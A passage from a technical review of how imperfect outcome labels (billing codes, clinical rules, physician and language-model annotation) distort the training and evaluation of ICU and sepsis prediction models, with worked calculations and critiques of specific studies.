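When both patients are cases or both are non-cases, their order is a coin toss. When the labels have the two patients the wrong way round, a good model loses the point because it ranks them correctly. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

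measured AUROC = (1 − *a* − *b*) × *A* + (*a* + *b*)/2

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this formula for any model that produces a score.

For the intubation rule that Jeddah and colleagues checked against physicians, *a* is 0.199 and *b* is 0.069. A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUROC of 0.732 × 0.90 + 0.134, or about 0.79, and a perfect model would measure about 0.87.

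Under the formula, wrong labels shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion, so the better of two models still tends to score higher, but by less. True AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 would be measured about 0.037 apart instead of 0.05, and a test set just large enough to distinguish the two models with correct labels would be too small.

Unlike the true AUROC, the AUROC measured against imperfect labels depends on how common the condition is, because *a* and *b* change with prevalence. Suppose a rule marks 90% of cases and 5% of non-cases. In a unit where 30% of patients have the condition, *a* is about 0.11 and *b* about 0.04, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.84. Across a whole hospital where 3% have it, false marks outnumber true ones, *a* rises to 0.64, and the same model's measured AUROC is also 0.64.

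### Sensitivity when the condition is rare

Measured sensitivity can fall even further than the AUROC. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of errors in labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. Without running a language model, they created 10,000 artificial cases, varied the labeller's sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100%, and tested hypothetical diagnostic models against the resulting labels.

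With a prevalence of 10%, a labeller that found every true case but had a specificity of 90% made a perfect diagnostic model appear to have a sensitivity of about 53%. Among 10,000 patients, the labeller marks all 1,000 true cases and 900 of the 9,000 others. The perfect model flags only the 1,000 true cases, so it seems to miss 900 of 1,900. (The abstract gives 53% for a labeller specificity of 95%, but the paper's formula gives 69% at that specificity.) The model's measured specificity stayed above 98%.

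At a prevalence of 90% the pattern reversed, and cases that the labels missed lowered the measured specificity instead. Early-warning models mostly predict rare conditions, so their test sets mainly need labels with few false positives. Chavoshi and colleagues give the same advice for rare findings in radiology.

### Errors that the model shares with the labels

The AUROC formula assumes that, among patients with the same true outcome, label errors are unrelated to the model's inputs. Missed cases must have the same distribution of inputs as correctly labeled cases, and non-cases wrongly labeled as cases must have the same distribution as other non-cases. Clinical rules often violate this assumption because they compute labels from the same record that supplies the model's inputs.

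A model scores higher when it shares the errors in the labels it is tested on. A model that reproduced the intubation rule exactly, mistakes included, would have an AUROC of 1.00 against the rule's labels but only about 0.87 (the average of the rule's sensitivity and specificity) against the physicians' labels. A model that always agreed with the physicians would score lower than this one on the rule's labels. If a model's errors were independent of the rule's, 0.87 would also be its highest expected score against the rule's labels, so a published score of 0.95 would suggest that the model had learned some of the rule's mistakes.

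The simulation shows how widely measured sensitivity can vary. In one example, a diagnostic model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the prevalence is 10%, and the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The measured sensitivity is about 65% if the model and the labeller make their mistakes independently, and 100% if their mistakes overlap as much as possible. The two results differ only in which patients the errors fall on, and the measured sensitivity alone doesn't show how much the errors overlap.

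Sepsis labels and sepsis models can both depend on clinicians' actions. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's first sepsis model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The reference labels combined SEP-1 with the Adult Sepsis Event, which takes cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection. In 85% of the septic stays, staff had ordered a test or treatment for possible sepsis before the patient met the criteria.

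| Scores included in the test | AUROC | Sensitivity at the hospital's alarm threshold | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Some of the drop occurs because an early score uses a shorter record. But the labels were the same in all three rows, and reporting only the top row would have credited the model with what the clinicians already knew.

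### What random errors cost in training

In training, it matters whether label errors are random or systematic. Errors are random here if every true case has the same chance of being missed and every non-case has the same chance of being wrongly labeled a case.

Take again the rule that marks 90% of cases and 5% of non-cases. A patient whose true risk is *p* gets a mark with probability

0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*

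With enough data, a model learns this probability instead of *p*. It predicts 5.9% for a true risk of 1%, 13.5% for 10%, and 47.5% for 50%. Patients keep the same order, so the model's true AUROC does not fall, but the predicted risks are wrong, especially for low-risk patients. A hospital that wants an alarm at a true risk of 10% has to set the threshold at 13.5%, which it can work out only if it knows the rule's error rates.

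Random errors do make learning slower. Menon and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible AUROC, and label errors multiply that limit by 1/(1 − *a* − *b*). For the intubation labels, the factor is 1.37. If the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as it does for simple models, training needs about 1.37², or 1.9, times as many cases to make up for the errors. For the rule above at a prevalence of 3%, it needs about eight times as many. These estimates are rough because they come from an upper limit, not from measurements.

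A rule can often label eight times as many cases to make up for random errors. Labels with purely random errors on 70,000 stays would be about as useful for training as correct labels on nearly 9,000 stays, which is far more than most projects can ask physicians to read.

### Patients who are tested less

Systematic label errors depend on the patient, and more data does not remove them. For example, if two groups of patients are equally ill, 10% of each group might truly have a condition. Staff test the first group often, so a rule labels 90% of its cases, but they test the second group less, so the rule labels only 50%. A model trained on these labels learns a risk of 9% for the first group and 5% for the second. Doubling the dataset makes the 5% estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to the true 10%.

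A test set labelled by the same rule cannot reveal the problem, because 5% of the second group are marked there too. Leaving group membership out of the inputs may not help either, since the number of earlier tests or the type of ward can indicate it. If the second group gets fewer tests because it receives less care, the model will raise fewer alarms for its patients and may cause them to receive less care again.

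Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, given unlimited data, a method that learns to classify well on noisy labels also learns to classify well on the true ones, even if the chance of an error varies from patient to patient. This result requires that a patient's chance of a wrong label does not depend on whether the patient has the condition. Missing tests break that requirement because they hide true cases and rarely create false ones. The researchers prove a similar result for the AUROC under some errors that depend on both the patient and the true label, but a hospital's errors may not be of that kind.

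Measuring the damage done by wrong labels requires a group of people who were tested whether or not a clinician saw a need. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from all its volunteers when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. The study compares blood results with the diagnoses and prescriptions in the medical records of 186,449 people. The volunteers were members of the general public, not intensive care patients, and the conditions studied develop over years.

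The researchers trained models on records from before enrolment to choose which undiagnosed people should have a blood test. The models used gradient boosting, the same method as LightGBM. Two versions had identical inputs, but one learned from recorded diagnoses and the other from the enrolment blood results. For each version, the researchers took the 10% of undiagnosed people with the highest scores and counted how many had a blood result in the disease range.

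| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the disease range with no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these with a record five years later | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found after training on recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

For anaemia, the model trained on blood results needed 11 tests to find a case, compared with 15 for the model trained on diagnoses and 33 for random testing. The gap was wider for clearer cases. The model trained on diagnoses found 48% fewer people with haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, so borderline results that doctors reasonably ignored cannot explain the whole shortfall. However, a single blood result is not a diagnosis. Of the people with anaemia-range values who remained undiagnosed and had a second measurement about four years later, only 26% were still in that range.

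Among people with diabetes-range blood sugar, 99% of those whose doctor had tested it in the previous year already had diabetes in their records, compared with 39% of those who had not been tested. Much of this gap arises because doctors regularly test patients they know to be diabetic. A model trained on the records still learns to associate frequent doctor visits with having the disease.

The effect differed between patient groups. Among undiagnosed non-white participants with diabetes-range results, the model trained on diagnoses identified 32% and the model trained on blood results identified 89%. The 89% is less impressive than it looks because that model selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, and about 3% of those selected by either model had diabetes-range results. The blood test may also give higher readings in South Asian and Black people than in others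 with the same blood sugar, so even the better label may have errors that vary by ethnicity.

Records sometimes miss fewer cases in disadvantaged groups. Doctors had recorded anaemia in 45% of affected people in the most deprived fifth of participants, compared with 34% in the least deprived fifth. They had recorded it in 57% of affected non-white participants, compared with 36% of affected white participants. Severity did not explain the differences. A project therefore has to measure the direction of the error in its own data before trying to correct it.

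Systematic errors, unlike random ones, can also reverse the ranking of models. Jeong and colleagues trained another model to predict which people would receive a diagnosis within five years. Among their gradient-boosting models for anaemia, it was the best when tested against later diagnoses, so a team with only the medical records would have chosen it, but it was the worst when tested against haemoglobin at enrolment.

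Intensive care staff measure blood pressure and oxygen in every patient, so gaps this large are unlikely in labels based on those measurements. They are more likely in labels based on lactate, bilirubin or blood cultures. The UK Biobank figures cannot be assumed to hold for septic shock, but the mechanism is the same.

### Weighting and removing doubtful cases

One remedy is to give doubtful labels less influence on training. Reamaroon (2021), in *Label Uncertainty and Learning Using Partially Available Privileged Information*, describes a version for ARDS, which the University of Michigan group had first published in 2019. Physicians gave each label together with a rating of how sure they were. The model was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates cases from non-cases with the widest margin. Training minimises

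½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ *c*ᵢ*ξ*ᵢ

*w* holds the model's weights, *ξ*ᵢ is the penalty for patient *i* for lying inside the margin or on the wrong side, and *C* sets how much the penalties count. In the ordinary method every *c*ᵢ is 1. The weighted method makes *c*ᵢ smaller when the physician was unsure of the label, so misplacing that patient adds little to the total penalty and the boundary depends mainly on patients whose labels the physician was sure of.

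ARDS suits this method because physicians often disagree about it. *Leveraging Multi-Annotator Label Uncertainties as Privileged Information for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* cites kappas below 0.27 for clinicians reading chest X-rays for the condition. There is modest evidence that weighting helps. *Detection of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome by Incorporation of Label Uncertainty* (Sabeti, Drews and colleagues) reports an AUROC on test patients 3.55% better than that of an ordinary support vector machine. The better model also learned from X-ray features available only during training, so the gain cannot be credited to weighting alone.

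Weighting labels by certainty works only if uncertain labels are more likely to be wrong. If a physician confidently makes the same mistake repeatedly, the wrong labels get full weight. A rule's labels also get full weight because they include no measure of certainty. Weighting therefore does little to correct errors caused by missing tests.

Removing doubtful cases amounts to giving them a weight of zero. This is simple and can be sensible in training when data are plentiful, although the model is then trained on few borderline patients and may behave unpredictably with them. Removing them from the test set is a mistake, because a hospital cannot leave out doubtful patients when it uses the model. At the seven US hospitals, 30% of patients had no unanimous label for sepsis. If a model were right for 70% of these patients and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be 87.5%, but a test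 that excluded the doubtful patients would give 95%.

Researchers can correct for how recording depends on the patient if they know what that dependence is. Jeong and colleagues estimated each person's chance of having a record and rescaled the model's output accordingly. The corrected model found more cases of kidney disease and anaemia than the uncorrected one. Training directly on blood results worked better than the correction for diabetes, and for anaemia with gradient boosting. The correction also needed blood results from some people to estimate those chances, and when only 10% of the training participants had results available, it was never better than training on those results alone. If better labels can be obtained for only a random tenth of the data, it may therefore be better to train on them than to use them to correct the rest.

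### A sepsis model trained on cleaned labels

*AI spots sepsis early using less data* (Yesil, September 2026) reported that a new sepsis model showed the value of cleaner training data. The article is based on a medRxiv preprint describing a system called STRIDE. Its developers started from billing codes for 356,610 encounters in seven hospitals and used a language model to correct the labels from discharge summaries. A version given only the first eight hours of data performed as well as or better than versions given 24 or 48 hours. Its AUROC was 0.960 on the development data and 0.878 on a separate group labeled by physicians.

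The report gives no result for the same model trained on the original billing codes, so it is unclear whether the cleaning helped. The comparison between eight and 48 hours is about the inputs rather than the labels. STRIDE ranked patients better than SOFA and Epic's model, but this may be because of its inputs, its size or its training on these particular hospitals.

The fall from 0.960 to 0.878 is more likely due to overfitting, harder patients in the second group, or label errors that the model had learned than to random errors left in the corrected labels. According to the formula, such random errors would lower the score on the development data. A discharge summary records what the treating team believed, so any sepsis they missed would stay unlabeled after the cleaning, and the model would be scored as correct for missing it too.

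Measured against the physicians' labels, the alarms had a specificity of 78.2% at a sensitivity of 80%. If 5% of patients had sepsis, about one alarm in six would be correct.

### A small test set labelled by experts

Having physicians label a modest test set, even when a rule labels everything else, is the easiest way to guard against a misleading score, as the STRIDE figures illustrate. For ARDS, *Development and external validation of a detection model to retrospectively identify patients (2025)* uses physicians' labels for training as well as for internal and external testing.

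The test set can be small because random sampling error is often less than the error from wrong labels. With 50 cases and 200 non-cases, a true AUROC of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.96. Testing against the intubation rule's labels would give estimates centred on 0.79, and a larger test set would only narrow the interval around that value. At 15 minutes a stay, reading 250 stays takes about 63 hours. If the condition is rare, finding 50 cases requires oversampling stays likely to be cases, then weighting the stays to correct for the oversampling.

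Researchers can also use these stays to estimate *a* and *b*, then solve the formula for the true AUROC and use it to correct the score on the large test set. This uses all the data, but it is accurate only if the label errors are unrelated to the inputs. If the model has learned the rule's mistakes, the correction inflates a score that was already too high. Scoring the model directly on the expert labels avoids this problem.

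Experts make errors too. If 5% of the marked patients and 5% of the unmarked ones in the expert set have the wrong label, a true score of 0.90 is measured as 0.86. Physicians who read the record after discharge also see much of what the model saw, so they may make some of the same errors. Having two physicians read each stay independently would double the reading time to about 125 hours, but it would show how large the physicians' errors might be.

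## Extending a small set of expert labels with models and language models

Physicians can label a few hundred stays to test a model, but training one usually takes thousands, so researchers look for ways to get many labels from a little expert work. Physicians can write a mapping once for software to apply, or write several rough rules for a statistical model to combine. A model can also be trained on physicians' existing labels to label more stays, and a language model can label stays from the record instead of a physician.

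### A mapping that physicians write once

Intensive care monitors sound many alarms, but in earlier studies fewer than 23% were actionable, meaning that staff intervened soon afterwards to stop the patient from getting worse. A model that recognised non-actionable alarms could help hospitals silence them. To train it, researchers need alarms labelled as actionable or not, but hospital records do not link an intervention to the alarm that prompted it.

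Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin found 20 earlier studies that had labelled alarms, and the largest dataset contained 12,671 alarms. The hospital's intensive care units logged about 13.5 million in under two years. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* describes how to label about half of these by rule.

1. Physicians grouped 14 types of alarm into five conditions, such as low oxygen saturation, and listed the drugs and changes in breathing support that would counteract each one.
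2. They sorted the free text in the record into ordered categories. Staff had entered airway devices in 1,033 different ways, including misspellings. Each category received a level, from 1 for no device to 9 for a tube in the windpipe, so that software could tell whether support had increased. The physicians did the same for ventilator modes, and they linked 840 drug codes to 47 active ingredients.
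3. They wrote eight rules that compare the record before and after an alarm. The time window is 30 minutes for breathing support and 15 minutes for drugs.
4. Software applies the rules to every alarm and records which intervention made it actionable.

For example, if an alarm for low oxygen saturation sounds at 10:00 while the patient is breathing 40% oxygen, it is actionable if a nurse raises the setting to 60% at 10:20 but not at 10:35. The test programs handled more than 1,000 alarms a minute, so labelling the 6.8 million alarms covered by the rules would take less than five days.

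Most of the known errors come from how staff fill in the record. They had rounded nearly 60% of drug times down to the nearest five minutes. If an alarm sounds at 10:02 and a nurse gives a drug at 10:04, the record may place the drug at 10:00, before the alarm, and a simple rule would then label the alarm nonactionable. Staff had also recorded 23% of changes to ventilators or their modes while the ventilator was on standby. The researchers added checks and short delays to handle these cases. Flint, Klopfenstein and colleagues, from the same group, had already called the amount of preprocessing a strong obstacle to using alarm data in *Utilizing Intensive Care Alarms for Machine Learning* (2022).

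Other errors come from the rules. Fluid counts as treatment only at 500 mL or more, because smaller amounts often just carry another drug. Giving a patient 250 mL for low blood pressure therefore does not make the alarm count as actionable. Treatments outside the chosen list, such as blood transfusions, do not count either.

An intervention may also follow an alarm by coincidence. If staff raise a ventilator setting every two hours on average for reasons unrelated to alarms, a 30-minute window will contain such a change about 22% of the time. That is nearly as high as the share of actionable alarms in the earlier studies. The researchers acknowledge that they can only presume that the alarm prompted the intervention, and they did not check the rules at the bedside. Having someone in the unit record the reason for each intervention for a few weeks would show how many labels result from coincidence.

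### Combining several unreliable rules

The alarm method has one set of rules, so a mistake in a rule causes mistakes in the labels. Weak supervision uses several overlapping rules and estimates how much to trust each one. *Snorkel* (2017) introduced widely used software for this. Its developers applied it to data including health records and X-rays, and concluded that the resulting training sets approached the quality of large hand-labelled ones.

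The rules are called labelling functions. Each function either assigns a label or abstains (*Automating Weak Label Generation for Data Programming with Clinicians in the Loop*, 2024). For ARDS, one function might label a patient positive if a radiology report mentions opacities in both lungs, negative if it describes clear lungs, and abstain if there is no report. Abstaining avoids treating an untested patient as healthy.

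*Analyzing the impact of climate change on critical infrastructure* (2023), which applies the method to scientific papers, describes the remaining steps. A statistical model estimates each function's reliability from how often the functions agree and gives each case a probability instead of a firm label. Researchers then train an ordinary classifier on those probabilities. The classifier can use inputs that the functions ignore, so it may recognise cases that none of them covers.

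The statistical model builds on the method of Dawid and Skene, with functions in place of physicians. A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy when nobody knows the true labels. Suppose that three functions always vote, that each is equally accurate for cases and non-cases, and that they make their mistakes independently. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies of the first two, then

(2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1) = 2 × (share of cases on which they agree) − 1

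Suppose the first and second functions agree on 74% of patients, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.64, where *a*₁ is the first function's accuracy. The first function is therefore 90% accurate, assuming it is better than guessing. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

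As with physicians, the answer is wrong if two functions share a source of error. Suppose the second and third both rely on antibiotic orders and therefore agree on 80% of patients instead of 62%, while their accuracies stay the same. The formula now estimates the accuracy of the first function at 75%, the second at 97% and the third at 82%. The best function appears to be the worst because the other two make the same mistakes. Snorkel's statistical model can represent such dependencies, but the quality of the correction depends on how accurately the model specifies which functions are related. This is a serious problem for sepsis, since so many rules use antibiotic and culture orders.

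*A novel model to label delirium in an intensive care unit* (Coombes, Coombes and Fareed, 2021) describes two simple rules for labeling delirium, each from an earlier study of fewer than 400 patients. The first labels a patient as delirious if they have a billing code for delirium or a prescription for an antipsychotic drug. Against bedside assessment, it had a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 97%. The second looks for eight words or phrases in the notes, such as "hallucination", whose positive predictive values ranged from 60% to 100%. Both rules depend on a clinician having noticed the delirium. Clinicians often miss the quiet form, in which patients are drowsy instead of agitated, so combining the rules would identify few of these patients.

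### Training a model on billing codes for delirium

Coombes and colleagues tried to improve on these rules by training a model to label delirium in 48,451 stays from the Boston database. Its inputs were counts of 31 things clinicians do or write when they suspect delirium, such as ordering a toxicology screen, prescribing an antipsychotic or writing "confus-" in a note. The researchers had no bedside assessments and considered the dataset too large for chart review, so they used billing codes as the labels for training and testing. Logistic regression performed best of the five model types, with an AUROC of 0.83.

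That figure measures how well the model predicts a code. Only 7.9% of the patients had one, but a review of 48 studies estimated that 31% of intensive care patients have delirium. The researchers therefore chose a threshold that would also mark patients without a code, hoping that many of them had delirium. In 1,000 typical stays, the model marks about 325, of which 63 have a code, for a positive predictive value of 19.7%. The label is a large improvement on the codes if most of the other marked patients had delirium, but useless for most purposes if none did.

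One of the researchers' two arguments for the second interpretation is that the model marks 32.5% of patients, close to the expected 31%. But the threshold determines that share, so a model that marked patients at random could match it too.

They also divided patients into four groups, by whether they had a code and whether the model marked them, and compared the groups' outcomes. Among marked patients, those with and without a code had similar 30-day and one-year mortality but differed in age, deaths in hospital and where they went after discharge. Of the ten comparisons in which the researchers expected two groups to be alike, only three showed no statistically significant difference.

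Length of stay may explain some of the similarity. The model counts events over the whole stay, and patients with a code stayed longer, so they had more time to accumulate events. The eight words alone gave almost the same sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value as all 31 inputs, although the larger model fitted the codes better by two statistical measures. Physicians could have estimated how many of the marked stays without a code were missed cases by reading a random sample of 100, which would have taken 25 hours at 15 minutes each.

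### Training a model on physicians' labels for ARDS

In *Open-source computational pipeline flags instances of acute respiratory distress syndrome*, Morales, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 12,623 chest imaging reports from three groups of patients at two Chicago-area hospitals. Physicians had already labelled each report for whether it described shadows in both lungs that fit the Berlin definition of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). The researchers trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict these labels from counts of the 200 most frequent words and word pairs.

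They then built a program that applies the whole definition to patients on a ventilator.

1. Find a low oxygen ratio measured after intubation.
2. Look for an imaging report within 48 hours that the trained model classifies as showing shadows in both lungs.
3. Look for a cause, such as pneumonia or sepsis, in the physicians' notes within seven days.
4. If there is none, check the notes and heart scans for heart failure, and label the patient negative if it is present.

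The amount of expert labelling determined which steps could use a trained model. A second XGBoost model, trained on 955 notes, recognised pneumonia well. Models for sepsis and inhaled stomach contents had AUROCs of only 0.74 and 0.61 in development, so the researchers identified these conditions by searching the notes for set phrases.

They tested the program on 100 patients from the Boston database, using an experienced intensive care physician's labels as the reference standard. An internal medicine physician also labelled the same patients.

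| Compared with the intensive care physician | Program | Internal medicine physician |
|---|---|---|
| ARDS cases found, of 31 | 29 | 26 |
| False positives, of 69 | 12 | 3 |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 92% |
| Kappa (calculated from the counts) | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Morales and colleagues emphasise that the program missed fewer cases than the internal medicine physician. That matters if the program is used to warn clinicians, because the treating physicians had documented ARDS in only 22.6% of the cases. If its output is used as a label, false positives matter too, and the internal medicine physician did better on those. Of the 41 patients the program marked, 12 did not have ARDS according to the reference.

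The program found 93.5% of patients with ARDS even though the imaging model found only 75.1% of the individual reports that the physician had marked. Patients had about ten reports each, and one positive report at the right time is enough, so missing a report often doesn't change the patient's label. For the same reason, a single false positive can mislabel a patient.

The sensitivity is uncertain because it is based on only 31 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 98%. The researchers also used the program's own output to choose the 100 patients from 3,712, aiming for equal numbers with and without ARDS. If the program marks about 40% of all 3,712, as it does in the sample, the sensitivity should carry over. If it marks only 20%, unmarked patients make up a larger share, and the same error rates imply a sensitivity of about 84%. A higher figure of 95.4%, from 943 patients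 at one of the Chicago hospitals, is less informative because the imaging model had trained on reports from those patients.

A project could also use the imaging model's probabilities to decide which reports physicians need to read, accepting the model's labels when the probability is very high or very low and sending the rest to physicians. The model's average probability was 22% for reports that both physicians labelled negative, 76% for those that both labelled positive, and 50% for those on which they disagreed. But the model learned from radiologists' reports rather than images, so if a radiologist misread a scan, the model and the physicians who read the report would make the same mistake.

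### A language model as annotator

A language model needs no training set because a physician can write its instructions in plain English. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used one in *RealICU* to extend physicians' labels for a test of AI systems that advise intensive care staff. They chose 930 half-hour windows from 94 MIMIC-IV stays, about ten per stay. At least two of five senior intensive care physicians independently labelled each window, using the record of the whole stay. The physicians judged whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, listed acute problems, rated the actions staff had taken, and noted actions that would be dangerous, called red flags.

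The researchers then gave the same task, also with the whole stay in view, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured its agreement with the physicians by the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Having found an F1 of at least 0.895 on every task, they used the model to label 11,862 windows from the same 94 stays.

| Task | Physicians' labels kept | Agreement between physicians | Language model's F1 |
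|---|---|---|---|
| Patient status | 921 of 930 (99.0%) | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Acute problems | 2,066 of 2,170 (95.2%) | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| Recommended actions | 2,198 of 2,328 (94.4%) | 0.826 | 0.895 |
| Red flags | 1,058 of 1,220 (86.7%) | 0.916 | 0.964 |

The language model seems to agree with the physicians better than they agree with each other. Part of the reason is that the researchers kept only the labels on which physicians agreed, so the F1 describes the easier cases. If they calculated the physicians' agreement after this step too, it is also too high. (The main text describes dropping whole windows, but the detailed counts show that the researchers dropped individual labels.)

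A rough worst case treats F1 as the share of labels that are right and counts every dropped label as an error. The figure for patient status would then fall only from 0.987 to about 0.98, so that finding holds, but the figures for recommended actions and red flags would fall to about 0.84. The red flags lost 13% of their labels, probably including many of the hardest judgements.

The score of 0.895 for recommended actions is weak evidence that the language model can tell good actions from bad ones, because physicians rated 94.8% of the recorded actions as best practice or acceptable. If an approved action counts as a positive, a program that approved every recorded action would have an F1 of about 0.97 on them.

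Both the physicians and the model also knew how each stay ended, so hindsight may have biased them in the same direction and raised their agreement. The model's instructions do warn that a patient may be stable or improving at one point and still die later.

The windows that physicians checked were also not typical of the ones the model labelled. The researchers took 80% of the physicians' windows from periods in which at least half of the recorded events were actions by staff. The median checked window came 75 hours after admission, compared with 208 hours for the windows the model labelled. Nobody measured the model's accuracy on the later, quieter windows that make up much of the larger set. A physician could do so by labelling a random sample of them without seeing the model's answers. The 11,862 windows come from only 94 patients, so they contain much less variety than the same number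 of windows from different patients would.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the three models the researchers tested against these labels, which could favour it if it repeats its own labelling mistakes. The published scores show no clear sign of this. With the researchers' own memory system, Gemini judged patient status correctly in 45.9% of the windows labelled by physicians, compared with 31.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Gemini's lead was smaller against its own labels, at 51.9% to 43.8%. But the two sets contain different windows, and the comparison would be more convincing if a model outside the test had made the labels.

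The gap between Gemini's two roles is much larger. As an annotator given the whole stay, it matched the physicians on patient status almost perfectly, but with only the data available at the time, it was right in less than half of cases. A label made with hindsight can be correct yet impossible to predict from the data available at the time.

### How far recorded actions can serve as labels

Using clinicians' actions as labels assumes that those actions were appropriate, and the physicians' ratings also test this assumption. The physicians rated 72.45% of the 2,196 recorded actions as best practice, 22.36% as acceptable and 5.19% as potentially harmful. One window in ten included at least one potentially harmful action. A model trained to recommend whatever staff did would learn these actions along with the good ones.

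The physicians knew what happened next and the staff did not, so the 5.19% is not a rate of medical error. It also covers only actions the staff took, although the physicians could separately add actions the staff should have taken.

For an outcome label, what an action shows about the patient matters more than whether it causes harm. An antibiotic may harm a patient with failing kidneys and still be good evidence of an infection, while a harmless one may have been given only as a precaution. The alarm labels from Berlin have a similar limit, because they record whether staff intervened, not whether the patient needed the intervention.

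### Language models and sepsis

Most of the studies that apply language models to sepsis records give them a narrower task than deciding whether a patient had sepsis. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in two San Diego emergency departments, where a language model judged whether the care of 301 patients had complied with SEP-1, the 63-step Medicare measure. The system ran Llama 3.1, a small model from July 2024, three times and took the majority answer, which agreed with expert reviewers in 92% of cases.

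About 78% of the patients had received compliant care, which makes chance agreement likely, but kappa is still roughly 0.77. The reviewers were checking the system's answers instead of judging the cases blind, and the team improved the system during the trial, both of which would tend to raise kappa. All 301 patients already had a clinician's diagnosis of sepsis and met Medicare's criteria, so the study cannot show whether the model would find cases that clinicians had missed.

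Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025), in *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, used language models to extract signs and symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infection. On a sample of 303 notes, their accuracy was comparable to that of physicians reviewing the records by hand. Extraction is easier to check than diagnosis because a reviewer can find, for example, the sentence that mentions a cough. The extracted symptoms could be better inputs for a rule or labelling function, which would still be needed to turn them into a label.

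*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) asked a language model directly, but only as a baseline, whether a patient had sepsis, yes or no, defining sepsis as a suspected or documented infection with organ dysfunction. In the main system, the model first extracted signs and symptoms and then weighed sepsis against other diagnoses. Splitting the task this way also lets a physician see which step went wrong.

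Onset time is even harder to label. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) describes using a language model to infer the earliest time at which the patient in a published case report meets the Sepsis-3 criteria. This label has the weaknesses of Sepsis-3 as well as the model's reading errors. For the timing of other events in the reports, two clinicians annotated the same cases, and the researchers compared how much the model disagreed with the clinicians against how much the clinicians disagreed with each other. This is the right comparison, but it covered only five reports.

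Results for other infections vary widely. Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, report high sensitivity on real clinical notes and expect the model to perform better with access to more of the patient's data. The 2026 review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found four studies that measured diagnostic accuracy. Sensitivity ranged from 80% to 100% (median 91%) and specificity from 35% to 100% (median 92%). If a language model with those median values labelled every patient in a hospital where 3% had the infection, only about 26% of its positive labels would be correct.

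## What the choice of label means for trusting a model in use

When a hospital uses a sepsis model, staff see a score and sometimes an alert, but not the labels used to build and test the model. Those labels determine what the score predicts and what its published accuracy refers to. Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the choice of label by evaluating one model on one set of patients against three definitions of sepsis.

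### One model against three definitions

Mass General Brigham trained version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on Sepsis-3 labels, then ran it in its nine hospitals from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Hiding the scores kept them from influencing the labels, because a doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and an antibiotic, and those orders can contribute to a positive label. The researchers included 198,494 encounters, about two-thirds of them emergency department visits after which the patient went home.

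| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |

The model performed best when tested against SEP-1 labels, although it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. Differences in onset time may explain part of this. The researchers used each septic patient's highest score before onset, but every other patient's highest score from the whole visit. A definition that places onset soon after arrival therefore gives the model little time to reach a high score for septic patients. Across the three definitions, AUROC was higher where onset was later.

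Patients who went home account for much of the overall AUROC. Their 135,163 visits included only 374 Sepsis-3 cases, and a model can easily rank most of these patients below those who need admission. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, one in ten had sepsis, and the AUROC fell to 0.75.

The model also did worse where patients were sicker. For single predictions of Sepsis-3 within the next eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the fall to intensive care patients being similar to one another, since most are at high risk and already have abnormal measurements. The label may also contribute, because in intensive care it depends mostly on orders for cultures and antibiotics.

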